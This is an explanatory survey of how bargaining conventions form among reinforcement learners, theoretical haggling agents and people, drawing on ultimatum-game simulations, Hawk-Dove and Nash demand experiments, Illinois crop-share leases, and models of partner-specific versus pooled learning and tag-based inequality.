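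Simple learners can sustain threats too. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) found that Q-learners that remember the last round can sustain the grim trigger strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and then never cooperates again.

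### Q-learners in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, the threat is to refuse an offer, which also costs the person who refuses. Suppose a responder receives 30 out of 100 units every round, and could get the proposer to offer 50 from then on by refusing once. Refusing costs 30 now and gains 20 in each later round, so it pays if

$$\frac{20\gamma}{1-\gamma}>30,$$

which means that γ must be above 0.6.

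*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether Q-learners would discover this. In the main runs, with the pot scaled to 100 units, the proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80, and the responder set a minimum acceptable offer from the same three values. Each agent's situation *s* was the pair's last offer and minimum. The agents swapped roles every round, kept a separate Q-table for each role, and chose at random 1 per cent of the time.

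Offers of 50 became the norm when the agents learned slowly (low α) and gave the future a lot of weight (high γ). When γ was only 0.1, responders had little reason to hold out for more, and slow learners settled on the low offer. When α was 0.9, agents overwrote their experience too quickly to form a stable pattern. Fair offers also became less common as the low option approached 50, because responders had less to gain by refusing it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, nearly all offers were fair when the low option was 10, about 80 per cent when it was 25, and about half when it was 45.

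The agents first abandoned combinations that led to no deal, and after about 60,000 rounds nearly every offer succeeded. In some pairs that were using the low offer, the responder then began to insist on 50 and the proposer gave in. In others, the proposer kept offering 30 and the responder went back to accepting it. Zheng and colleagues report that each pair then kept the convention it had reached. A figure of 80 per cent fair offers therefore mostly reflects how many pairs became fair, not how often a typical pair was fair.

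Their formula for the proposer's values helps explain why the conventions last. For a single refusal to make a proposer abandon an established offer of 30, the learning rate has to exceed

$$\frac{0.2}{0.7-0.5\gamma},$$

which is 0.8 when γ is 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same reasoning implies that it would take about 16 refusals in quick succession. Random exploration almost never produces that many.

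"Fair" has a narrow meaning in these runs because the agents swapped roles. If a pair always used the low offer, each agent got 70 as proposer and 30 as responder, averaging 50, just as with equal offers. The results were similar in the more informative runs, where Zheng and colleagues fixed the roles so that a low offer gave one agent 70 every time.

They also put 50 agents on a one-dimensional lattice, where each played with its two nearest neighbours. The agents chose the fair option more than 80 per cent of the time. Each agent kept separate Q-tables for its two neighbours, so what it learned from one had no effect on how it treated the other. The lattice was therefore closer to a collection of separate pairs than to a mixing population, and the result doesn't show a population adopting a shared norm. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*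 (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study on a two-dimensional lattice in which agents learned whether to raise, lower or keep their offers and the minimums they would accept. Fairness again depended on valuing past experience and future rewards, and it was higher than among agents that copied their neighbours.

#### Agents that also value fairness

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave the agents a second goal. Roles were fixed, and both agents received a bonus whenever their payoffs were equal. Each agent kept one Q-table for payoffs, $Q_P$, and another for the bonus, $Q_F$, and chose the action with the highest value of

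$$(1-\omega)Q_P+\omega Q_F.$$

When ω was zero, the agents optimised only for payoffs, and about 85 per cent of offers and minimums were 50. Raising ω brought the share of fair offers close to 100 per cent.

With a bonus worth 20 units, responders mostly insisted on 50 at ω = 0.2, mostly accepted 30 at ω = 0.5, and mostly insisted on 50 again at ω = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues describe the responders at ω = 0.5 as forgiving. Their lower minimum lost them very little, because proposers were already offering 50 to get the bonus, and it saved the deal when a proposer made a low offer by accident. At ω = 1, responders had no preference between the three minimums, because a refusal leaves both sides with nothing and so counts as equal.

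For bargaining, a change in what the proposer could see matters more. In a real ultimatum game, the proposer finds out whether the responder accepted, but not the lowest offer the responder would have taken. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the proposer could base its choice only on its own last offer. When neither side gave fairness any weight, both settled on the low offer. The learning rate and γ were the same as before, so patience and a long memory were not enough to sustain the fair convention. But this proposer couldn't even take into account whether its last offer had been accepted, so the result doesn't settle how much a proposer needs to see. The original assumption fits the Nash demand game better, because both agents state their demands openly.

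### Lowering demands over time

Infra-Bayesian haggling is a theoretical account of learners that start with high expectations and give them up one at a time. Two equally complex agents cannot in general hold exact models of each other, so an agent that predicts its partner by assigning probabilities to complete models may not have the true one among them. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses hypotheses that rule out some of the partner's behaviour and leave the rest open, and it judges each hypothesis by the worst case that hypothesis allows.

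In the 30/50/70 game, a buyer of this kind would proceed as follows:

1. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, such as "if I always ask for 70, the seller will ask for 30".
2. It picks the hypothesis that promises the most and acts on it.
3. It discards the hypothesis as soon as the seller does something the hypothesis rules out.
4. It moves on to the most promising hypothesis left.

If the seller does the same, both ask for 70 in the first round and both first hypotheses fail. The buyer might next expect to get 70 in three rounds out of four and 30 in the fourth, for an average of 60. The agents keep lowering what they expect until their expectations are compatible. Similar agents would probably end up near 50 each. If the seller has fewer ambitious hypotheses to test, it lowers its expectations faster, and the buyer might end up with 60 and the seller with 40.

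They also have to coordinate their timing, so that the buyer expects to concede in the same round in which the seller expects to get 70. The account therefore assumes that agents give enough weight to "password" hypotheses, in which the partner starts to cooperate after a particular sequence of moves. It also assumes that the game never ends, that agents know their own payoffs, and that every hypothesis leaves a way to recover from a mistake. The last assumption excludes grim trigger, because an agent that defected to test a partner using that strategy could never regain its cooperation.

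The proved result applies to a single learner. If one of the learner's hypotheses is true, then as γ approaches 1 the learner's long-run payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. One of the hypotheses is always that the partner may do anything. That is bound to be true, but in the 30/50/70 game it guarantees only 30, which the learner could have got by asking for 30 from the start.

An informal argument supports the conjecture that two hagglers will reach a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome. The conjecture allows for an exception, in which one agent falls back on its safest strategy and the other plays the best reply. In the 30/50/70 game, one agent would then ask for 30 and the other for 70, which wastes nothing but is as unequal as the game allows. With three agents, haggling can be wasteful. In one example, the agents could have received 3, 3 and 1, but they end up with 2, 2 and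 0 because the first two commit to a deal as soon as their demands are compatible.

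## Do people form bargaining conventions in experiments and markets?

People in bargaining experiments already know customs from everyday life, above all the equal split. To watch a new convention form, experimenters have to make the equal split hard to apply or choose a game in which it can't last. When they do, groups often settle on a convention, which can be very unequal.

### Unequal splits between equals

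In theory, two populations can settle on an unequal split even if neither has an advantage. Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, report that this happened among people with equal endowments who played a symmetric bargaining game. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, see only weak evidence of convergence in those results when players belonged to two populations, and none when everyone belonged to one. They also note that the groups played at most 70 rounds.

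Oprea and colleagues ran a stricter test with the Hawk-Dove game, using these payoffs:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | **15, 3** |
| **Dove** | **3, 15** | 9, 9 |

A Hawk is like a player who asks for 70 in the 30/50/70 game, and a Dove is like one who asks for 30. Two Doves get 9 units each, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either could get 15 by switching to Hawk. The only possible conventions are the two unequal ones in bold.

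Theory predicts that in a single population, where nobody can tell who should be the Hawk, two-thirds of choices will be Hawk. At that share, Hawk and Dove both earn 5 on average. When there are two populations and members of each meet only members of the other, theory predicts that one population will come to play only Hawk and the other only Dove.

Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students and one had 10. The students played for 20 periods of two minutes and could change their choice at any moment. In ten periods, each student played against everyone else in the session, and in the other ten, only against the other half of the group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the students did not know which one was in force.

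When everyone played everyone, the share of Hawk choices reached about two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. The two halves of the group ended up about 23 percentage points apart in how often they chose Hawk, roughly what chance would produce. When the halves played only each other, the gap grew to about 60 points. On average, about one player in the more Hawkish half was still choosing Dove, and one or two in the other half were still choosing Hawk. By the end of these periods, the groups earned 77 per cent of the maximum total, compared with 55 per cent when everyone played everyone. The unequal convention therefore increased total earnings, although a Dove who always meets Hawks gets only 3, less than the 5 that each player can expect when everyone plays everyone.

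These conventions also survived some disruption. At the start of each period, the computer gave every student a random first choice. Sometimes this put one half clearly above two-thirds Hawks and the other clearly below. When the more Hawkish half was the same as in the previous period, the old convention returned about 90 per cent of the time. When the other half was more Hawkish, the old convention returned only about half the time.

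Two minutes of continuous play lets players adjust much more than most experiments do. In an earlier study by Friedman, games lasted 10 to 16 rounds, and two-population groups came within one player of the unequal convention in only 14 per cent of cases. Neither study shows that people would choose an unequal split if an equal one were also stable, because Hawk-Dove has no stable equal split.

### The pull of the equal split

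The contract game has a stable equal outcome, and groups tend to reach it when they can see each other's payoffs. Hwang and colleagues ran three pilot sessions with visible payoffs, and all three reached the equal-payoff convention within a few rounds. For the main sessions, they hid the other side's payoffs so that participants couldn't apply a norm from outside the experiment.

A hundred students took part in five sessions, with ten people on each side playing 200 rounds. There were five possible contracts. Each person saw what they would earn from each one and how many people on the other side had chosen it in the previous round. All five sessions reached a convention. Three settled on the Nash solution, one on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and one on equal payoffs. Each session gives only one observation of a convention, so five sessions are weak evidence about which convention is most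 likely, but they do show that similar groups can reach different conventions in the same game.

The equal split attracts people even when one side is in a stronger position. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, had participants do a repetitive task to earn their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would get without a deal. In theory, each extra unit of disagreement payoff should raise a player's share by half a unit. The actual effect was smaller, especially in the Nash demand game. It came close to the theory only when participants could exchange proposals freely and one of them had a disagreement payoff above half the total, so that accepting an equal split would have lost that person money.

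Normal offers also vary from place to place. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, cite an experiment by Roth and colleagues, who ran the same ultimatum game in Japan, Israel, the United States and Yugoslavia and found that the most common offer differed between countries. Responders' willingness to accept an offer depended much more on how far it was from their country's most common offer than on its absolute size.

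### Training groups to start from different conventions

In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) tried to replace any bargaining customs that groups brought with them. They studied 252 students at the University of Michigan, in 21 groups of 12. The students played a Nash demand game in which player I could get up to 10 lottery tickets and player II up to 5. Each ticket added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10. The students switched between the two roles and met a new partner each round.

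Each group first played ten practice rounds against computer opponents whose demands moved gradually toward one of four solutions. The students then played 40 rounds against each other. The table covers the 16 groups in the main experiment, four for each solution. The last two columns give the distance, in tickets, between the groups' typical demands and the solution they had practised.

| Solution practised | Player I gets | Player II gets | Distance at start of real play | Distance at end |
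|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Largest total | 9.9 | 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

Practice could start the groups near any of the four solutions, but they soon left the two that lay outside the range of the game's equilibria. Demands slightly over the limit still had some chance of success, which reduced the set of equilibria to twelve, ranging from 6.3 tickets for player I and 3.6 for player II to 9.3 and 2.5. Of the four solutions, only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lie in this range.

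Near the equal-gains solution, player I gives up nearly four tickets for each extra ticket player II gets. Demanding an extra tenth of a ticket for player I therefore reduces the room for agreement by only about a quarter as much as demanding an extra tenth for player II. Player I can demand more at less risk, and as player I's demands rise, player II does better to ask for less.

The groups that started near the largest total moved away from it because, in any single round, the player with the smaller share could do better by asking for more. They would have done better overall by staying. Since everyone played both roles, each person would have averaged 6 tickets a round, compared with 5.65 at the Nash solution and 4.1 at equal gains.

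Players had very little to gain by changing their demands. When the equal-gains groups began playing each other, a player could gain at most about 0.6 of a ticket (about six cents) this way, and by the end only about a tenth of a cent. Participants also had unusually good information. They saw everyone's latest demands, and a marker showed how much each possible demand would earn against them. Five more groups that practised the equal-gains solution without the marker also moved away from it, but they could still see the demands. The experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly people would adjust if they knew only about their own deals.

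After the last round, Binmore and colleagues asked participants what would be fair. The median answer in each group closely followed its median final demand, so groups that had ended with different demands also disagreed about fairness. The link was much weaker for individuals, whose final demands explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in their answers. About 35 per cent of participants said that people ought to play fair in such a situation, and the rest thought it acceptable for people to use whatever bargaining power they had.

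Groups in Hwang and colleagues' pilots quickly moved to equal payoffs, which were an equilibrium of the game. In the Michigan game, equal payoffs were not an equilibrium, and groups trained to start with them drifted away. An outside norm can apparently help people choose between equilibria, but it does not easily keep them at a split that individuals gain by abandoning.

### Carrying a convention to a new partner

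What students learned from computer opponents in the Michigan practice rounds affected their first demands of real people, which is a simple case of transfer. An experiment at the University of Virginia tested transfer between people by replacing one side of the group halfway through.

The 72 students bargained over $10, of which $3 initially belonged to the proposer and $7 to the responder. The proposer demanded a new division. If the responder refused, each paid $2 and a random draw gave the whole $10 to one of them. Everyone knew the proposer's chance of winning the draw, which was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent depending on the session. If both sides cared only about money, proposers would demand $3, $5, $7 or $9 respectively, and responders would accept.

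Each session started with six proposers and six responders. They played seven rounds, then six more with the roles reversed. Six newcomers then replaced the original responders and played against the original proposers.

In their first round, proposers had asked for splits closer to even than the theory predicts. Those with a 20 per cent chance of winning demanded $4.67 on average, and responders refused every demand above $3. From their first round with the newcomers, the same proposers made demands close to the predictions. Those with an 80 per cent chance asked for $8.67 on average. Some newcomers refused these high demands at first, but refusals became less common over the next six rounds. The newcomers also made demands close to the predictions when they later became proposers.

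The experienced players therefore kept their earlier terms, and the newcomers learned to accept them and then to use them. But this game has only one predicted division for each chance of winning, so the newcomers might have reached the same demands without experienced opponents, as the original players had. There was also only one session for each chance of winning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experience carries over than that one side can spread an arbitrary convention.

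#### Teaching strangers to take turns

Turn-taking is a more demanding test, because both partners have to know the pattern. In *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) had 192 students at the University of Hong Kong play the same game with seven different partners, one after another. After each round, a pair had a 90 per cent chance of continuing.

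In the game, two people each choose a good or a bad fishing spot. In the version with less conflict, if they choose different spots, the person at the good spot gets 98 and the other gets 42. They get 49 each if both choose the good spot and 21 each if both choose the bad one. In the version with more conflict, the corresponding payoffs are 120 and 20, 60 each, and 10 each. Taking turns at the good spot gives each person an average of 70 in both versions. In any single round, however, the good spot gives a higher payoff whatever the other person does. If the partner is at the good spot, someone who takes the bad spot to start the turn-taking gets 7 less than they would at the good spot in the first version, and 40 less in the second.

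The table gives the share of pairs that took turns, among pairs that played more than four rounds. "Experience" means having successfully taken turns with an earlier partner.

| Who had experience | Less conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
| neither partner | 20% | 7% |
| one partner | 28% | 24% |
| both partners | 100% | 100% |

Experienced players often tried to teach their partners to take turns. In the version with more conflict, experienced players with an inexperienced partner took the bad spot in nearly 40 per cent of first rounds, compared with about 10 per cent for inexperienced players. Cason and colleagues could identify a teacher in 42 turn-taking pairs with one experienced player, and in 29 of those the experienced player was the teacher. The median pair was taking turns within three rounds. One teacher alternated for 11 rounds without a response, and the partner joined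 in only after the teacher seemed to have given up.

Most attempts to take turns with an inexperienced partner still failed, and only about a quarter of those pairs took turns. Some of the effect of experience may come from selection, because people inclined to take turns are more likely to have done so before. In about 16 per cent of first rounds between two experienced players, both took the bad spot, but they always resolved this if the match lasted more than four rounds.

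All of these participants played the same game with each new partner, so the results don't show whether a custom carries over to a different kind of deal. The Hawk-Dove experiment comes a little closer to testing this, because it changed who met whom halfway through without telling the students. They adapted to the new arrangement, and the order of the two arrangements made no qualitative difference to the main results.

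### Crop shares in Illinois

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. Farm leases can show whether similar customs exist where people bargain over a large part of their income.

In a crop-share lease, a tenant farms the land and pays the owner with part of the harvest. Young and Burke analysed 935 such leases from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. The tenant's share could have been any percentage, but nearly all leases used one of three simple fractions. The usual fraction differed between the north and south of the state.

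| Tenant's share | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

The direction of the difference makes economic sense, because southern soil is poorer on average and a tenant there needs a larger share to earn the same income. Within each region, however, shares hardly vary with soil quality. The best farms in a county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst, yet almost all northern tenants get half. Southern tenants also tend to get a larger share than northern tenants on soil of the same quality.

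#### How custom could produce two regions

Young and Burke explain the pattern with a model in which landlords care about both income and local practice. When a lease comes up for renewal, the landlord offers a share that the tenant will accept. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing a tenant's share $x$ satisfies

$$\log P(x)=\text{constant}+\beta\left[(1-x)s+\gamma n(x)\right],$$

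where $s$ is the farm's expected income per acre, $n(x)$ is the number of neighbours using the same share, and γ measures how much landlords value conformity. The parameter β has the same meaning as in the logit rule.

Young and Burke simulated an imaginary state with 200 farms, each with eight neighbours. Good, medium and poor land earned $85, $70 and $60 an acre, and tenants wouldn't work for less than $32. The north had good and medium land, and the south had medium and poor. When γ was zero, tenants mostly got 40 per cent on good land, 50 per cent on medium and 60 per cent on poor.

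When γ is 3, a landlord with good land whose eight neighbours all give tenants 50 per cent will do the same. Cutting the tenant's share to 40 per cent would earn the landlord another $8.50 an acre, but matching the eight neighbours is worth 24. In the simulation, most northern farms settled on 50 per cent and most southern farms on 60 per cent, with a few pockets of other shares.

Raising γ to 8 made each region more uniform but didn't merge them. A single custom for the whole state would have to give tenants at least 60 per cent, because half the income from poor land is only $30. Northern landlords would then lose $7 or $8.50 an acre compared with a 50 per cent custom. Keeping two customs creates a mismatch only for farms near the boundary.

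The model shows that conformity could have produced the Illinois pattern, but doesn't prove that conformity did. The survey located farms only by county, so Young and Burke couldn't measure how strongly farms influenced their neighbours.

#### Other explanations

One standard economic model predicts that the same share is efficient on every farm, but it also predicts that tenants will put much more labour into each acre of better land, which Young and Burke say the data don't show. Wages don't explain the larger southern shares either, because average wages are lower in the south.

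Other lease terms could also compensate for a uniform share. They do so to some extent between regions, since the tenant paid for all the seed in 85 of the 89 leases that gave tenants two-thirds of the corn. But in 748 of the 755 leases that split the corn equally, landlord and tenant also split the cost of seed equally, so the division of seed costs doesn't adjust for soil quality within the north.

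Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, examined tenants' earnings using records from more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994. Tenants on better land kept a sizeable part of the extra income it produced, even after she allowed for other inputs, tenants' skill and risk. A rival model by Allen and Lueck explains simple fractions as giving tenants good incentives, but it assumes that competition matches the best tenants with the best land, and Burke found no evidence of such matching.

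Landlords' market power doesn't explain the pattern well either. Landlords who could dictate terms would offer smaller shares on better land, leaving tenants with no more than they could earn elsewhere. In Illinois, tenants on good land earn more than that. Burke also describes the market as competitive and its workers as mobile, and many tenants lease from several owners. Market power might affect the general level of shares, but it wouldn't explain their uniformity.

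Custom is therefore the most convincing explanation for the uniform shares within each region, although a survey of existing leases can't show how the customs began. Burke suggests that landlords with good land may accept less income under the custom because following it avoids a long negotiation that might sour the relationship, and shows the tenant that the landlord will be easy to deal with.

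## When does experience with one counterparty shape behaviour toward the next?

An agent's experience with one counterparty affects how it treats the next if it keeps both sets of dealings in the same record. A buyer could keep one record for all sellers, one for each seller, one for each group of sellers, or a general record alongside one for each seller. The choice matters most when sellers differ, because the buyer then has to judge how far its past deals apply to a new seller.

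### Four ways to keep records

Suppose a buyer in the 30/50/70 game remembers 100 demands. The 60 from city sellers were all for 70 units, and the 40 from country sellers were all for 50. The buyer now meets a new city seller who always asks for 50. The buyer asks for 30 as long as it thinks the chance of a demand for 70 is above 40 per cent, so it earns 20 units a round less from this seller than it would by asking for 50.

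| Record | First demand | Rounds before it settles on 50 | Units given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| one for all sellers | 30 | 51 | 1,020 |
| one for each seller | a guess | 1 at most | 50 at most |
| one for each group | 30 | 91 | 1,820 |
| a mixture (explained below) | 30 | 6 | 120 |

Pooling means keeping one record for all sellers. It gives the buyer the most evidence about a new seller, and it works well if sellers are all alike. One odd demand among a hundred barely changes the record. But the buyer adjusts slowly to a seller who is different, and when it does, it also changes what it asks of every other seller. After 51 rounds with the new seller, the buyer also asks other city sellers for 50. They still ask for 70, so the buyer gets nothing.

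Keeping a separate record for each seller prevents a buyer's experience with one from affecting its behaviour toward another, but the buyer starts with no information about each seller and is easily misled early on. If a seller who normally asks for 70 happens to ask for 50 in the first round, the buyer asks for 50 in the second and loses the deal. Separate records are almost useless to a buyer who meets most sellers only once.

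Group records do worst in the table because the new seller is unlike other city sellers, but they do best with typical sellers. A buyer that keeps group records asks for 30 in the city and 50 in the country, and averages 38 units if 60 per cent of its deals are in the city. With a pooled record, it would ask everyone for 30. If a few powerful sellers make most of a group's deals, the group's record mainly reflects their terms.

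The mixture, or partial pooling, treats the general record as if it were a certain number of earlier meetings with the new seller. Let $r$ be the rate at which sellers in general ask for 70, and let $w$ be the number of meetings that this rate counts for. If the new seller has asked for 70 in $k$ of $n$ actual meetings, the buyer's estimate for that seller is

$$\frac{wr+k}{w+n}.$$

Here $r$ is 0.6. Suppose $w$ is 10. After five demands of 50, the estimate is 0.6 × 10/15, or exactly 40 per cent, and after six it is 0.6 × 10/16, or 37.5 per cent. The buyer therefore asks for 50 from the seventh round. A single accidental demand of 50 would have lowered the estimate only to about 55 per cent, so the buyer would have kept asking for 30.

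The best weight depends on how much sellers differ. With $r$ at 0.6, the buyer needs slightly more than $w/2$ rounds to change its demand, so a weight of 2 takes two rounds and a weight of 50 takes 26. A low weight is better when every seller has their own terms, and a high weight is better when the market has a firm custom, because an unusual demand is then probably a mistake.

### Beliefs about the community and about a partner

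A buyer can also learn the community rate from experience. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, developed a model of this kind of learning to explain how people agree on names for things. Each agent has beliefs at two levels. At the community level, Θ describes what people in general mean by their words. At the partner level, $\phi_k$ describes what partner $k$ means by them. After observing some conversation $D_k$ with that partner, the agent updates both using Bayes' rule:

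$$P(\phi_k,\Theta\mid D_k)\;\propto\;P(D_k\mid\phi_k)\,P(\phi_k\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta).$$

The first term measures how well a given set of meanings explains what the partner did. The middle term represents how closely a partner is likely to follow the community, and the last represents what the agent already believed about the community. With a new partner, the agent relies on its beliefs about the community, but evidence about the partner increasingly outweighs those beliefs as it builds up.

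An agent also learns about the community from its partners, and how much it learns depends mainly on how many partners it has had, and much less on how often it met each one. Suppose each seller always makes the same demand, either 50 or 70, and the buyer starts out considering every possible proportion of the two types equally likely. After dealing with one seller who asks for 70, whether once or a hundred times, the buyer puts the chance that the next seller will do the same at 2/3. After three such sellers, it puts the chance at 4/5. A buyer that counted a hundred demands from one seller as if they came from a hundred different sellers would be about 99 per cent sure that the next would ask for 70.

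The two-level model is hard to mislead because it can attribute odd usage to the individual, such as a child or a non-native speaker, and leave its beliefs about everyone else nearly unchanged (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020, *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*).

In one simulation, a listener had to work out which of two objects a speaker meant, and met a new speaker every four rounds. All the speakers used the same word for the same object. The listener started at chance with the first speaker, learned quickly, and then fell back almost to chance with the second. By the fourth speaker, it started at about 75 per cent accuracy. A listener that kept a separate record for each speaker would have started at chance every time, and one that pooled all speakers in a single record would not have fallen back.

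Pooling caused a different problem when all the agents were learning. In the 2021 simulations, each agent in a group of four played eight rounds with each of the other three in turn. Two pairs could settle on different words for the same object and then have to swap partners. Under pooling, current partners used overlapping words in 99 per cent of cases before the first swap but only 85 per cent after it, because agents held on to what they had learned from their previous partner. Agents with separate records agreed with their current partners, but the group never developed a common vocabulary. Only agents with partial pooling came to agree with those they weren't currently paired with while still agreeing with their partners.

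### Naming objects with successive partners

People behave much like the partial-pooling agents. Hawkins and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark in which pairs repeatedly described the same figures, sometimes starting with a long phrase and ending with a word or two. When a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. In a later experiment by Fay and colleagues, people in groups of eight communicated by drawing. At first they started afresh with each new partner, but with later partners their initial drawings increasingly resembled the ones they had settled on before. That study had only four groups.

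To test the model on a larger scale, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people online and put them in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 trials with each of the other three members of their group, one partner at a time. A coloured icon showed players that their partner had changed. On each trial, the speaker saw which of four abstract figures was the target and described it in a chat window, and the listener tried to pick it out. Both then saw whether the choice was right, and each correct choice earned a four-cent bonus. Partners took turns as speaker.

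The three ways of keeping records predict different patterns in the length of descriptions:

| | Within a partnership | When the partner changes | First description for each new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| pooling | gets shorter | no jump | gets shorter |
| separate records | gets shorter | jumps back up | stays about as long |
| partial pooling | gets shorter | jumps back up | gets shorter |
| people | got shorter | jumped back up | got shorter |

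Listeners' accuracy followed the same pattern. It rose with each partner, dropped when the partner changed, and started higher with each new partner.

The wording converged too. Hawkins and colleagues checked whether two speakers' descriptions of a figure shared any content words. Current partners' descriptions often did throughout, and descriptions from people who were not currently paired did so increasingly often. Pooling predicts that agreement between partners will drop after the first swap. They found no evidence of this, though with 23 groups they could have missed a small drop.

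Practice could also explain part of the result. People might keep separate records for each partner but get better at describing figures, which would also shorten their first descriptions to new partners. The best evidence against this is that descriptions became similar within each group but differed between groups, since practice alone wouldn't make the members of a group choose the same words. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding unrelated trials or varying the time spent with each partner to separate the two explanations.

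Some researchers also expect people to generalise differently depending on where they think their partners come from. Someone who believes the next partner has already played with the others has more reason to reuse a short name than someone who expects a beginner. Agents paired at random often can't recognise each other, and then they can't keep a separate record for each partner.

### What doesn't carry over to bargaining

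In the naming game, both players earn the bonus when the listener picks the right figure, and neither has a reason to care which words they use. A speaker's words are therefore honest evidence of what the speaker means, as the model assumes. Sellers don't have the same reason to be honest. A seller who would settle for 50 may ask for 70 to influence the buyer's record.

A buyer that adapts to each seller separately is easy to influence. Suppose the community rate is 0.3, so the buyer starts by asking for 50, and that this rate again counts for ten meetings. If a seller insists on 70 and loses two deals, the buyer's estimate rises to 5/12, or about 42 per cent, and the buyer drops to 30. The seller has lost 100 units but then gains 20 a round, so it recovers the loss in five rounds. If the buyer instead pooled 100 past demands from all sellers, with the same rate, the seller would have to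 lose 17 deals, worth 850 units, and would need 43 more rounds to recover them. But the buyer would then ask every other seller for 30 as well.

Who adapts also matters. When two people use different names for a figure, either can switch without losing out, but a bargainer who gives way gets the smaller share. Hawkins and colleagues mention that differences in power or status might make one side adapt more than the other, but leave this for future work.

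Uncertainty about a new partner also has different effects in naming and bargaining. A speaker who is unsure what a new partner will understand says more, which takes little effort, and the two can drop the extra words once they understand each other. A buyer who thinks a new seller is equally likely to ask for 50 or 70 asks for 30, because a certain 30 is better than an even chance of getting 50. The seller may learn from this cautious demand to ask for 70, and the buyer's opening can then become the convention.

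The naming experiments are therefore good evidence that people keep track of both individuals and the community. They don't show that keeping track this way leads bargainers to efficient or equal terms.

### Meaningless tags and lasting inequality

When agents keep separate records of how each group bargains, those records can create differences between the groups. Axtell and colleagues showed this by adding tags, visible marks with no effect on payoffs, to their model of agents who remember recent demands and usually make the best reply to them. Without tags, only the 50/50 norm can sustain itself.

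When agents have tags, each is either dark or light and remembers its opponents' tags along with their demands. An agent makes the best reply to the demands it remembers from agents with its current opponent's tag, or chooses at random if it remembers none. Dark and light agents follow the same rule and have equally long memories.

Axtell and colleagues ran the model with 50 agents of each kind, memories of 20 demands, and a 20 per cent chance of choosing at random. Four runs from different random starting points reached four different outcomes:

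| Periods | Between groups | Among dark agents | Among light agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | equal | equal | equal |
| 150 | equal | equal | fractious |
| 225 | dark 70, light 30 | equal | equal |
| 260 | dark 70, light 30 | equal | fractious |

"Fractious" means agents ask for 30 or 70 but hardly ever 50. In the last run, the light agents concede to the dark ones and fail to agree among themselves. These runs show that each outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

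A small accidental difference between two groups can grow into a norm. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, gives an example in which 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other make the high demand when dealing with the other group, and the rest make the low one. The high demand is 70 and the low demand, which always succeeds, is 30. Members of the more aggressive group earn 49 on average by asking for 70, because 70 per cent of their opponents concede. Members of the other group average only 28 by asking for 70, so they do better by asking for 30. The first group therefore becomes more aggressive and the second less so.

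Once the norm is in place, everyone's records support it. A light agent expects dark agents to ask for 70, and they do. If it asked for 50, it would usually get nothing. The records are accurate, so better memory or more careful reasoning about the next deal would not help the light agents.

Random demands rarely upset the norm either. Suppose a dark agent remembers 20 demands by light agents. It will keep asking for 70 unless at least six of those demands were for 50. If light agents usually ask for 30 but choose at random 20 per cent of the time, they ask for 50 about once in 15 deals, so the dark agent usually remembers only one or two such demands. For the norm to change, many dark agents would also have to change their demands at about the same time. Equal splits within and between groups are still the only stochastically stable outcome, but the population may take even longer to reach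 them than it would without tags.

### The same game with a different choice rule

How easily inequality arises in this model depends on how agents learn. In Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, agents play the same game but don't remember what their opponents asked for. Instead, they keep a score $J_j$ for each demand $j$, based on what that demand has earned them. After each deal, they update the scores and choose their next demand with probability $P_j$:

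$$J_j\leftarrow(1-\gamma)J_j+\pi_j,\qquad P_j=\frac{e^{\beta J_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta J_i}}.$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of the total that the agent just earned by making demand $j$, and it is zero for the two demands it didn't make. The parameter γ is the rate of forgetting, not the weight on future rewards that it denotes in Q-learning. As in the logit rule, β sets how strongly agents favour the demand with the best score.

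Under this rule, an agent experiments less as it becomes more settled. In the main simulations, γ was 0.05 and β was 2. If an agent always asks for 50 and gets it, the score for that demand approaches 0.5/0.05 = 10 and the other two scores approach zero. The chance that it tries a different demand is then about four in a billion. In the original model, by contrast, agents choose at random at the same rate however long a norm has lasted.

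Weisbuch found that several of the original results change:

- Norms are permanent when β is high enough, whereas in the original model random choices eventually upset any norm.
- Individual agents don't keep switching between 30 and 70. Without tags, a population can still contain both demands, but nearly every agent sticks to one of them.
- An untagged population can also get stuck with everyone asking for 30. Each agent earns 30, and 40 units go unclaimed in every deal, but hardly anyone tries another demand.
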